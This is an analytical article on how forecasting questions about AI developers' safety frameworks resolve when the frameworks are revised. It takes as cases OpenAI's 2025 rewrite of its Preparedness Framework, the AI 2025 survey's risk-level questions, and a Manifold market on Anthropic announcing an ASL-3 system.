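# Forecasting questions that resolve on AI developers' safety frameworks, and what happens when the frameworks are revised

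## Safety frameworks and the questions that resolve on them

A safety framework is a voluntary, published policy in which an AI developer links dangerous capabilities of its models to safeguards. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Because the frameworks name levels of danger in advance, forecasters use them to measure AI progress. On the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and in surveys, people estimate when a developer will report that a model has reached one of these levels.

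The question of whether Anthropic will announce an "ASL-3" system by a certain date can be hard to resolve, even though Anthropic publishes a safety report, called a system card, with each major model. ASL stands for AI Safety Level, Anthropic's numbered scale. The levels at first described models, but from October 2024 they described sets of safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards while saying that it had not established whether the model needed them. Forecasters could argue for Yes because Anthropic used the label, or for No because it had not found that the model needed those safeguards. More testing by outsiders would not settle the disagreement, because the question is about what Anthropic announces.

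### What a safety framework does

The developer describes a capability threshold, an ability that would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, and tests its models for that ability. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer applies the safeguards and, in most cases, publishes what it found.

AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an archived copy of version 2.0 of Anthropic's framework, sets one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model with that ability requires ASL-3 safeguards against misuse and theft. Under this version, Anthropic tests a model in full when it is "notably more capable" than the last fully tested model, which means at least four times the effective compute or six months' worth of accumulated improvements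 in fine-tuning and similar techniques. Staff test versions of the model without the safety training that might hide an ability. They write a Capability Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide.

Under this procedure, Anthropic has to show that a model is below the threshold. If it cannot, it commits to treating the model as if it had passed the threshold. A model may therefore get ASL-3 safeguards because Anthropic found it dangerous or because Anthropic could not rule that out, and a forecaster who sees only the safeguards cannot tell which.

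The published finding can be an equally close call. Anthropic (2026) announced on its policy page in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, which concerns the automation of entry-level AI research. It added that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. Anyone forecasting a question on that threshold was therefore predicting a judgement by Anthropic's leadership at least as much as a test score.

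Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has had two levels that trigger safeguards, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it can meaningfully help novices create known threats. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI reaches a decision. Staff send a Capabilities Report to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which assesses the level and makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and may act without the group, but a board committee can review that decision and the board itself can reverse it. OpenAI commits to publishing its results for major deployments, but not to alerting anyone outside the company if a model reaches Critical.

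Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, or CCLs. In version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, one CCL covered models that could substantially accelerate AI research, for example to twice the pace of 2020–2024. The company says it aims to inform government authorities when a model reaches a CCL and poses a material risk to public safety. Stelling and colleagues found no commitment to share evaluation results with the public. A question about whether the company "will report" that a model has reached a CCL could therefore resolve No even if a model had reached one and Google DeepMind had followed its own policy.

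All three companies write their own thresholds, run the tests and announce the results. Outside checks are limited. None of the twelve developers that Stelling and colleagues examined committed to letting external evaluators publish their reports without interference. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, though it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

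### How a forecasting question gets its answer

Every forecasting question needs resolution criteria, a written description of which events settle it and how. It also needs a deadline and a resolver, the person or body that decides the outcome. A simple question resolves Yes or No, or is annulled, which closes it without an answer or a score. The platforms also call this kind of outcome "ambiguous" or "N/A".

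Only Metaculus administrators resolve questions on the site. They treat the resolution criteria as something like a legal contract and give them priority over any background text. They resolve a question as Ambiguous when the facts are too uncertain to decide it, and annul it when the facts are clear but an unforeseen event has overturned one of the question's assumptions. Metaculus does not score forecasts in either case. In the site's own example, a forecaster who holds 80% for five days on a question that resolves Yes earns 14 points a day, or 70 in total. If the question had been annulled, the forecaster would have earned no points.

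Several other Metaculus rules bear on frameworks. If administrators judge a source obsolete, they try to replace it with a functional equivalent, unless the question specifies otherwise. They may clarify the criteria of an open question, but they hesitate to change its meaning in a way that harms people who have already forecast. For unusually important questions, Metaculus can name a Resolution Council, an individual or group with authority to decide the outcome. Metaculus advises question writers to consider how their criteria would apply if something unexpected happened, and it generally rejects questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve. Comparing two versions of a framework and a long system card could easily take longer than that.

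Manifold is a prediction market that uses a play currency, mana (M). Traders buy shares that each pay M1 if they turn out right. According to Manifold, a market's creator resolves it and may use their own judgement, and moderators step in only in exceptional circumstances. The creator can also resolve a market at a percentage between Yes and No. Only moderators and staff can annul a market, by resolving it N/A.

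An N/A resolution on Manifold reverses the trades. Suppose a trader buys 300 Yes shares at an average of M0.40, for M120. A Yes resolution pays M300, a No resolution pays nothing, and N/A returns the M120. Suppose a second trader bought the same shares and sold them at M0.70 before the market ended, making M90. That trader keeps the profit if the market resolves Yes or No, but Manifold takes it back if the market resolves N/A, even if this leaves the trader with a negative balance. On Metaculus, annulment only deprives forecasters of a score they might have earned.

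Manifold expects creators to clarify their criteria when events make the original ones unworkable, according to its *Guidance for running a market*. If a creator is inactive and the criteria are unclear, three moderators must all agree on a reading, or the question resolves N/A. If a creator's resolution looks wrong but is defensible, Manifold tells moderators to comment and leave it in place. The same wording could therefore resolve differently on Manifold and Metaculus. Metaculus administrators look for a reading that is fair to everyone who relied on the text, whereas a Manifold creator can decide what the question was really about, so traders also have to predict the creator's interpretation.

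### How often the frameworks change

The table lists the versions of Anthropic's framework up to July 2026, and those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind up to September 2025.

| Framework | Versions and dates |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) | 1.0 (19 September 2023), 2.0 (15 October 2024), 2.1 (31 March 2025), 2.2 (14 May 2025), 3.0 (24 February 2026), 3.1 (2 April 2026), 3.2 (29 April 2026), 3.3 (26 May 2026), 3.4 (8 July 2026) |
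| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | 1, "Beta" (18 December 2023), 2 (15 April 2025) |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 1.0 (17 May 2024), 2.0 (4 February 2025), 3.0 (22 September 2025) |

A question open from 1 January to 31 December 2025 would have spanned five revisions, with at least one at each of these companies. That count somewhat overstates the risk to such questions, since many revisions leave the thresholds alone. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy amended a footnote about which insiders its security measures had to stop, and version 3.2 dealt with outside review of its risk reports. Other revisions change more, such as version 3.0, a complete rewrite that no longer organised the policy around ASLs.

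A resolver mainly needs the developer to explain what it changed. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, studied whether developers do this as part of a wider assessment first released in December 2025. It covered the frameworks that twelve developers had published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A developer that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51%.

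Two developers, xAI and Google DeepMind, revised their frameworks during the study, so the researchers could compare the old and new texts. xAI's February 2025 draft committed the company to have outside teams test its safeguards. The final version, published in August, dropped that commitment and changed "would" to "may" elsewhere. xAI also removed the draft's specific capability thresholds, although Grok 4's results on cyber evaluations exceeded them. A question tied to the draft could have resolved Yes on results that crossed no threshold under the final framework.

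Google DeepMind changed the critical capability levels themselves between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework. It merged two cyber thresholds that had quantitative benchmarks into one definition. For AI research, it replaced the example of a doubling over 2020–2024 rates with acceleration over "historical rates", without giving a number. It also introduced a provision for weighing a model's added risk relative to competitors when deciding on deployment.

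Stelling and colleagues judged that these revisions weakened the commitments and that neither company had clearly justified them. They argue that without change logs, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer has learned something or lowered its standards. The evidence is narrow, covering one revision at each of two companies and only published text, which may not match internal practice. The scores also involve judgement, and the criteria describe an ideal borrowed from older industries. For forecasting, though, the comparison of wording before and after a revision matters most, and it does not depend on the scores. Anthropic is a partial exception because it publishes a change log and, for most versions, a marked-up comparison with the previous text. Stelling and colleagues also credit it with explaining at length why version 3.0 dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally.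 Such a log does not prevent a developer from changing a threshold, but it lets a resolver see what changed.

### Three ways a question can fail

A revised framework can drop a category that a question depends on. When OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, it stopped tracking persuasion, one of the four categories for which it had published risk levels. If a question asks whether OpenAI will report a certain persuasion level by a deadline, the answer, taken literally, is No, because OpenAI will not publish such a report. If it asks what the level will be on a given day, there is no current level to use, and on Metaculus that would point towards annulment. Two questions about the same category can therefore resolve differently because of small differences in wording that their writers may not have considered.

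A developer can also keep a category and redefine its threshold. Until March 2025, Anthropic had a single threshold for automated AI research, which a model would pass either by fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher or by dramatically accelerating the pace of AI development. Version 2.1 split this into two thresholds with different safeguards. A question written in January 2025 about whether a model would reach "the AI R&D threshold" could then refer to either one. The lesser ability was enough under the old text, but a resolver using the new text might reasonably ask which threshold the writer meant. Forecasters who had assumed different answers would have been forecasting different events.

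Finally, the developer can announce a safeguard instead of a finding, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. This required no revision, because version 2.0 of its framework already said that Anthropic must act as though a model has passed the threshold when it cannot show otherwise. A question on whether a model "is deployed under" ASL-3 safeguards then resolves Yes, while a question on whether Anthropic "determines" that a model has reached the threshold resolves No, at least until a later announcement. Vaguer wording, such as "reaches ASL-3", may leave the answer unclear. Metaculus's rules call for annulment if the fault is in the question, and for Ambiguous if Anthropic itself does not know what the model can do. Forecasters are not scored in either case.

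## The OpenAI risk-level questions in the AI 2025 survey

OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, when four forecasting questions about the old version still had more than eight months to run. The questions came from a survey run by AI Digest, which publishes explainers and demonstrations about AI, and the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, May 2025) is the organisers' account of the survey. It was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents after filtering. They could answer up to eleven questions about the end of 2025: five on benchmark scores, four on OpenAI's risk levels, one on AI companies' revenues and one on public concern. The survey page, AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, linked to copies of the questions on Manifold and Metaculus.

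The organisers recruited mainly through X and a newsletter, so the respondents were people who already followed AI closely. Epoch AI, a research institute that analysed the results with the organisers, reports that 73% said they had some experience in the field, though mostly five years or less. Half expected machines that outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from such machines above 10%.

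### The questions and the forecasts

All four questions began "Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st 2025" and then named a category and a minimum "pre-mitigation score". The term comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), under which OpenAI rated a model Low, Medium, High or Critical in each of four categories, once without its safeguards (the pre-mitigation score) and once with them. For the pre-mitigation score, staff tested base models and versions fine-tuned for the misuse in question, to find out the worst a model could do. OpenAI could release only models that scored Medium or lower with safeguards in place, so a High pre-mitigation score did not by itself rule out release.

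Each question asked whether some OpenAI model would score at least one level above o1-preview, a reasoning model from September 2024. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

| Category | o1-preview's level | Level in the question | What a model at that level could do | Median forecast | Organisers' final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | Medium | Make attackers much faster at key tasks, for example by saving more than 2x the time | 60% | Yes |
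| CBRN | Medium | High | Help an expert develop a novel threat, or help someone with basic training create a CBRN threat | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium | High | Persuade as effectively as a "country-wide change agent" | 40% | Annulled |
| Model autonomy | Low | Medium | Chain varied actions and acquire resources, or do well-specified coding tasks on a small code base | 65% | Yes |

The organisers' publications give different starting levels. Binksmith and colleagues wrote in May that o1-preview had scored Low on CBRN and Medium on cybersecurity, but the year-end table that Epoch AI published reverses the two scores. The year-end table is right. The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as medium risk for persuasion and bioweapons* reports that OpenAI's scorecard for the o1 models rated CBRN and persuasion Medium, and cybersecurity and model autonomy Low. OpenAI later rated the full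 o1 model Medium on chemical and biological threats and added "same as o1-preview". A Medium cybersecurity score for o1-preview would also have answered the cybersecurity question before the survey opened. The error did not affect any result, because each question stated the level it required.

The step from Medium to High on CBRN depended largely on whether a model could help novices as well as experts. OpenAI had limited evidence on this when it rated o1-preview. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the company was still developing a hands-on laboratory test of this. According to the post, a High rating would have required OpenAI to add safeguards before release, while a Medium rating required nothing special. Respondents were therefore forecasting how OpenAI would judge incomplete evidence, a judgement that affected its own release schedule.

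### Two answers before the rewrite

The model autonomy question resolved first. On 31 January 2025, eleven days after the survey closed, OpenAI (2025) reported in the o3-mini system card that o3-mini was its first model to reach Medium on model autonomy. It attributed the rating to better coding and research engineering. The model still did poorly on tests of the real-world machine-learning research ability required for a High rating. Its cybersecurity score was still Low.

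Deep Research, OpenAI's agent for long research tasks, then reached Medium on cybersecurity before the framework changed. Binksmith and colleagues recorded both questions as Yes in May. This required no interpretation, because OpenAI had reported scores in the terms the questions used, under the version of the framework they assumed. Metaculus also resolved its copies of the cybersecurity and autonomy questions Yes.

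Both results depended partly on timing. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the first under version 2 of the framework, reported only that the two models did not reach High in any category. Under the old scale, a model below High could be either Low or Medium, and the survey's questions depended on that difference. If OpenAI had released o3-mini and Deep Research after 15 April instead of before, the questions would have had no published answer.

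### What OpenAI changed in April 2025

In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI removed the Low and Medium levels, saying they had played no operational part in its preparedness work, and kept only High and Critical. It also required the risks it tracks most closely, which it calls Tracked Categories, to be plausible, measurable, severe, new relative to the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

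Persuasion did not meet the criteria. OpenAI argued that many of its dangers need society-wide solutions. It said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

OpenAI split model autonomy into three categories. AI self-improvement became a Tracked Category, with a High threshold set at an impact equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024. The ability to act for long periods without direction and the ability to survive and replicate became Research Categories, which OpenAI studies without setting High or Critical thresholds. OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological threats to the Research Categories. It explained that it could not fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that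 physical barriers such as access to fissile material remained high.

CBRN thus shrank to "Biological and Chemical", and the text of its High threshold changed too.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Help for novices | Anyone with basic training in a relevant field can create a CBRN threat | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background can create known biological or chemical threats |
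| Help compared with what | High level: unstated. Low level: textbooks and search engines | Unlimited access to the tools available in 2021 |
| Help for experts | Enough for High if an expert can develop a novel threat | Enough for Critical if the novel threat is highly dangerous; otherwise not enough for any level |

A model that reaches High under the new text would almost always have reached it under the old one. The old text required only "a CBRN threat", so a single biological threat was enough, and the two descriptions of a novice are nearly the same. A possible exception is a model that helps novices far more than the tools of 2021 did but little more than the AI systems already available in 2025, because the old text did not make clear which comparison counted. A model that was High under the old text is much less certain to be High under the new one. For example, a model that helped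 experts design a mild but novel pathogen would have been High in 2023 and below High in 2025. Neither version states how many novices would have to succeed, or how often.

OpenAI's earlier language supports treating the two thresholds as close to equivalent. In the Deep Research system card, published under the old framework, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats, and that this would cross its High threshold. It adopted almost the same wording in April.

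A resolver could not have relied on the new version's change log for this comparison, because it omits the loss of the expert route to High in biology. The log does record the move of nuclear and radiological threats and the removal of persuasion. The blogger Zvi warned at the time, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, that the log was incomplete, and objected that OpenAI was downgrading or excluding key risk areas.

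### Persuasion

o3-mini scored Medium on persuasion when it came out in January 2025, and OpenAI reported no High score before it dropped the category. The literal answer was therefore No, but the organisers annulled the question. Binksmith and colleagues said in May that it would resolve ambiguous, and the year-end table lists it as N/A, with the note that OpenAI had removed the category.

Annulling the question was fairer than resolving it No. Respondents had estimated how persuasive OpenAI's models would become and whether the company would say so, but by April the company had stopped making that judgement. A No would have rewarded low forecasts because of a change that had little to do with why most respondents had made them. However, annulment gave no credit to anyone who had lowered their forecast because they foresaw that OpenAI might drop the category.

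Critics disputed the removal. The critique *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* concedes that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but argues that OpenAI should still track the higher levels, since a framework exists to measure risks long before they become problems. OpenAI has since returned to the subject in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which lists "harmful manipulation" as a key risk category. The company wrote that framework to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The new category does not help resolve the survey question, which needed a score on the old scale by the end of 2025.

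### How the CBRN question went from ambiguous to Yes

As with the persuasion question, Binksmith and colleagues wrote in May 2025 that they would not be able to resolve the CBRN question, because OpenAI now tracked CBRN differently. At that point OpenAI had not reported a High rating in biology under either version of its framework, though its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* said to expect one from upcoming models.

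In July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. The *ChatGPT agent* system card explains that the company decided to treat the launch as High in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. Fortune (2025) described it as the first product OpenAI had classified as High for biological risk. Boaz Barak of OpenAI also used the word "classified" in a statement quoted in *GPT Agent Is Standing By*.

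The organisers counted the question as Yes when they published their results after the end of the year. Epoch AI's article justifies this by quoting the High threshold from the 2023 framework and saying that GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, "seems to have met this bar" by giving non-experts meaningful help.

That reason does not quite fit the question, because it concerns what GPT-5.2 could do, whereas respondents had forecast what OpenAI would report. Epoch AI's table makes the same substitution. It rephrases the question as whether the risk level would rise from Medium to High, which leaves out both the report and the pre-mitigation score. Yes is an easy answer to the rephrased question but harder to defend under the original wording, though there is a better case for it than the one Epoch AI made.

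The change of category matters little, because a High in biology and chemistry nearly always implies a High on the old CBRN scale. The missing pre-mitigation score is also less of a problem than it seems, because under version 2 OpenAI still measures what the model can do without safeguards, by testing a variant that almost never refuses a request on safety grounds. The change log describes repeating the tests on the safeguarded model as a flawed approach. In effect, OpenAI had dropped the post-mitigation score and kept the pre-mitigation score under a new name.

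The phrase "reported by OpenAI ... as having" such a score is harder to interpret. A company that treats a launch as High while saying that it lacks definitive evidence has not plainly reported that the model is High. On the other hand, scores under the old framework were also decisions made under uncertainty. For o3-mini, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group set the post-mitigation levels equal to the pre-mitigation ones "to err on the side of caution", and OpenAI still published them as scores. A precautionary High in 2024 would probably have appeared on the scorecard as High. On balance, Yes is a reasonable reading, though annulling the question would also have been defensible.

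The organisers' timing is harder to defend. Between May and December, neither the question nor the framework's treatment of CBRN gave them a new reason to change their position, but OpenAI had announced a High. If a High under the new category counts as Yes, the lack of one by the deadline should count as No, and respondents could have known this in May if the organisers had said so. Instead, the organisers' statement in May implied that they would annul the question whatever happened. If they would still have annulled it when OpenAI announced nothing, the question could end only as Yes or void. A respondent who had forecast 5% could then lose from a Yes but never gain from a No.

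Lifland was largely responsible for the decision. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* explains that Lifland's role included both deciding resolutions and choosing the scoring method, and that Lifland had therefore committed to staying anonymous on the leaderboard. Anonymity prevents an organiser from publicly claiming a good rank under rules they set, but it does not give respondents a way to contest a ruling. The published explanation for this ruling is very short.

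### The same questions on Metaculus

Metaculus administrators resolve the site's copies of the questions independently of the survey's organisers. They resolved the cybersecurity and model autonomy questions without difficulty. The CBRN and persuasion questions were still unresolved in July 2026, more than six months after the deadline stated in them, with forecasts at 10% and 15% respectively.

A year earlier the CBRN forecast had been much higher. In July 2025, Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024) had nine forecasters and a community prediction of 40%, with a range of 25% to 65%. It was scheduled to resolve on 1 January 2026. The forecast fell by 30 points during a period when OpenAI classified its first model as High in biology, and ended far from the organisers' answer of Yes.

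So few people forecast that a couple of them could have moved the number, but its direction is still informative. Annulled questions aren't scored, so forecasters have reason to consider only the cases in which the question resolves Yes or No. Anyone who accepted the organisers' eventual reading should have forecast close to 100%. A figure of 10% suggests that the remaining forecasters took the wording literally and expected a No, because they thought OpenAI had stopped issuing pre-mitigation scores for CBRN and so could not report one.

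Metaculus's rules allow more than one outcome. The rule on obsolete sources favours using the new biology threshold and resolving Yes, but the rule on overturned assumptions favours annulment, since few forecasters could have foreseen OpenAI's rewrite of its framework. The new framework has no equivalent threshold for persuasion, so annulment is the natural result for that question.

Harvard's AI Safety Student Team ran a second copy of the persuasion question, Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2025), for eight days in February 2025. Its ten forecasters ended at 41%, almost the same as the survey's median of 40%. OpenAI removed the persuasion category two months later, and there is no sign in the forecast that any of them had allowed for that possibility.

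### What the results can show about forecasting skill

Epoch AI gave a mixed verdict on the four questions, finding that the median respondent had correctly expected the cybersecurity and autonomy levels to rise but had underestimated CBRN. How well the group did depends heavily on the CBRN ruling, as Brier scores show. The Brier score is the square of the gap between a forecast and the outcome, where Yes counts as 1 and No as 0. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The organisers used a different scoring method, but the Brier score is easy to check by hand. The median forecasts score 0.16 on cybersecurity and 0.12 on autonomy. On CBRN, the median forecast scores 0.49 if the answer is Yes and 0.09 if it is No.

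| Treatment of the two disputed questions | Questions scored | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN Yes, persuasion annulled (the organisers' final result) | 3 | 0.26 |
| Both annulled (the organisers' position in May 2025) | 2 | 0.14 |
| CBRN No, persuasion annulled | 3 | 0.12 |
| Both No (the literal reading) | 4 | 0.13 |

The median respondent did either slightly worse or clearly better than someone who always said 50%, depending on how one reads a single sentence about CBRN. The forecasts are the same in every row. Even the favourable rows are weak evidence, because they rest on two to four outcomes that all depended on one company's models and reporting. A year of fast progress at OpenAI would raise all the risk levels together, so the questions are not separate tests of skill.

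The CBRN miss may still reflect a real error. Epoch AI found two themes in the explanations that some respondents left. Some expected OpenAI to avoid reporting higher risk, but Epoch AI thinks this explains only a small part of the miss, since it would have applied to every category. More importantly, many doubted that models could give much help to non-experts, though Epoch AI thinks they were right that models would struggle to develop truly novel threats. *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* summarises a separate study that suggests a similar error. Biology experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, expected certain dangerous AI capabilities no earlier than 2030, although testing indicated that models already had some of them.

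This makes it likely that respondents underestimated AI in biology, but it does not show that 30% was a poor forecast of the event in the question. Respondents had to combine the chance that a model would be able to help novices, the chance that OpenAI would say so in 2025, and the chance that it would do so through a pre-mitigation score. Models progressed faster than expected, OpenAI announced a precautionary High, and the pre-mitigation score disappeared. The Yes resolution does not show how well respondents estimated each of the three chances.

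The damage to individual rankings is smaller, since only four of the eleven questions were about the framework. Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third, registered predictions in December 2024 and judged a year later, based on the organisers' resolutions, that the framework predictions had turned out "fine". A different ruling on CBRN might have changed that judgement, but it would have affected only one of the ten answers that counted. Lifland's short summary of the group's performance covers benchmarks, revenue and public concern, but not the risk levels.

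Resolving the benchmark questions also required some judgement. After publishing its analysis, Epoch AI revised the result on OSWorld, a test of computer use, from 66.3% to 72.6%, and the final figure for RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, covered only five of the seven tasks. These decisions moved an answer by a few points, so a nearly correct forecast stayed nearly correct. On a Yes or No question about a risk level, the resolver's interpretation can make a good forecast score badly.

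## The market on Anthropic announcing an ASL-3 system

Manifold's *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3* let traders bet on whether Anthropic would do so before the end of 2025. To count, Anthropic or its leadership had to assert publicly, "clearly, credibly, and without hedging", that one of the company's AI systems is ASL-3. Otherwise the market would resolve No on 1 January 2026. The market's rules covered precautionary designations in advance, whereas the organisers of the AI 2025 survey had to decide after the fact whether one counted as a report.

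The market's definition of ASL-3 was copied from the blog post that launched Anthropic's framework in September 2023. It covers systems that "substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse" compared with non-AI sources such as search engines and textbooks, or that show "low-level autonomous capabilities". Anthropic introduced these lines as "a very abbreviated summary", and the market left out the more detailed criteria in the full policy. That policy counted a model as ASL-3 if it already had such abilities, or would have them after further work costing less than 1% as much as its training. For autonomy, the policy set a pass mark of 50% on a list of tasks.

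### How ASL-3 stopped being a kind of model

The 2023 summary uses "ASL-3" to describe a system, which was the looser of the term's two uses even then. In a footnote to version 1.0 of the policy, Anthropic wrote that "ASL-N" primarily meant a set of safety measures, much as a biosafety level specifies how to handle dangerous organisms. Calling a model ASL-3 was "colloquially useful" shorthand for saying that its capabilities merited those measures. Anthropic used this shorthand elsewhere in the document, for example when it classified Claude 2 as ASL-2.

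In October 2024, Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) introduced separate Capability Thresholds for what models can do and kept the term ASL only for safeguards. According to the change log reprinted in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the term "previously also referred to models".

By the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the statement that a system "is ASL-3" had no official meaning. The closest statements Anthropic could make were that a model operated under the ASL-3 Standard or that it had passed a threshold that calls for that standard. The market's label was closer to the first, but its definition was closer to the second.

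The definition also no longer matched the thresholds. In 2023, low-level autonomy was enough for ASL-3. In 2024, Anthropic turned that threshold into a checkpoint, which prompts more testing and faster preparation of safeguards but does not automatically trigger the safeguards. Anthropic explained that the levels of autonomy it first considered would not require the ASL-3 Standard. One trader had commented on the market that the autonomy criterion "isn't that hard" and that a model would probably meet it by 2025. The trader may have been right about the models, but after the revision, meeting that criterion was no longer a reason for Anthropic to call a model ASL-3.

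The misuse criterion became narrower and more precise. The 2023 summary named no particular attacker, but the weapons threshold in force in May 2025, called CBRN-3, concerns help given to people with basic scientific training. Anthropic compares what these people could do with the model to what they could do with the online resources available in 2023. It assumes that they have funding and up to a year, but no specialist expertise at the start.

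### What Anthropic announced with Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released two models together in May 2025, Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 Standard and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. The ASL-3 safeguards include classifiers that screen Claude's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of information relevant to weapons. They also include more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned.

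Anthropic said it had not classified the model. Its *System Card* (2025) states that the company had "not yet determined whether Claude Opus 4 has definitively passed" the threshold, and calls the safeguards "a precautionary, provisional action". *Activating ASL-3 protections* adds that Anthropic might remove or adjust the safeguards if it concluded that the model was below the threshold.

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after launching Claude Sonnet 3.7, its previous leading model, that its next most advanced model would get the stronger safeguards even if it had not yet found them necessary. It wanted the safeguards ready before it needed them and expected to improve them with use. Activation was therefore weaker evidence about Claude Opus 4's abilities than it appeared to be, because a somewhat less capable model might have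 launched under the same safeguards.

### Ruling out and ruling in

Anthropic also gave a reason based on test results, which was that it could not rule out that the model had passed the threshold. To keep a model under ASL-2, Anthropic must make a case that the model is "sufficiently below" every relevant threshold. The case has four parts:

- a map of the most likely and consequential threats
- tests showing that the model lacks the skills those threats need
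- evidence that a realistic attacker could not draw more out of the model than the testers did
- a forecast of how further training and better techniques would change the results before the next round of testing

If any part fails, the ASL-3 safeguards apply, even if Anthropic thinks it unlikely that the model has passed.

Suppose Anthropic applied the safeguards whenever it saw more than a 10% chance that a model had passed the capability threshold. Anthropic has published no such figure, but under this rule an outsider could infer from activation only that the company's estimate was above 10%. Classifying the model as ASL-3 would require the company to conclude that the model had passed the threshold.

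In a footnote to the same policy, Anthropic warned of "a substantial period" in which models are not demonstrably close to a threshold but Anthropic still cannot rule out the risk. That version took effect on 14 May 2025, shortly before the release, so anyone who had read it could have known that Anthropic might apply the safeguards without finding that the model had reached the threshold.

The distinction was still easy to miss. A reader of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked how Anthropic distinguished a model that had "reached ASL-3" from one it treated as if it had. The reader also asked whether the lack of a finding that the model had reached ASL-3 meant that the company had not technically broken its original commitment. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define its ASL-4 evaluations before training any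 ASL-3 model, so the classification affected whether it had kept that promise.

### Why the tests did not settle it

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg's analysis for Epoch AI, examines how Anthropic reached its conclusion. The best-known figure comes from a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while other groups could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

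The control group averaged 25%, and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, which Anthropic reports as an uplift of 2.53 times. Under the thresholds Anthropic had set, an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk at acceptable levels, and an uplift of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk.

| Test | Marks set by Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
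| Weapons-planning trial | Acceptable at 2.8× or less, significant added risk at 5× or more | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Long virology task 1 | Rule out below 0.50, rule in above 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Long virology task 2 | Rule out below 0.50, rule in above 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.635 |
| Bioweapons knowledge questions | Concerning if better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Safeguards applied at release | | ASL-3 | ASL-2 |

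Claude Opus 4 was on the acceptable side of the line in the planning trial, but Anthropic judged the result "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out ASL-3. This caution was reasonable. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same 63% would have given an uplift of about 2.9 and crossed the line. With so few people in each group, and a stated margin of 13 points on both averages, a three-point difference could easily be chance.

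The trial was also poorly suited to showing that a model had passed. Since the control group averaged 25%, even perfect plans would have given only a fourfold uplift, short of the upper mark. Anthropic also had an alternative mark, a raw score of 0.8, which Claude Opus 4 did not reach either. Every participant had at least one critical failure, and Anthropic regards written plans as a much weaker proxy for the real task, which also takes materials, persistence and hands-on skill.

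The two virology tasks came closer to a positive finding. They tested whether Claude, working as an agent, could design the steps of acquiring a pathogen and write the laboratory protocols. Claude Opus 4 scored above the rule-in mark on the first task and in the undecided zone on the second. *AI and Biological Risk*, a forecasting analysis on Substack, also places the first result above the rule-in mark, though tentatively. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists, who questioned the models over three days, found substantially increased risk in some parts of the process, but also critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

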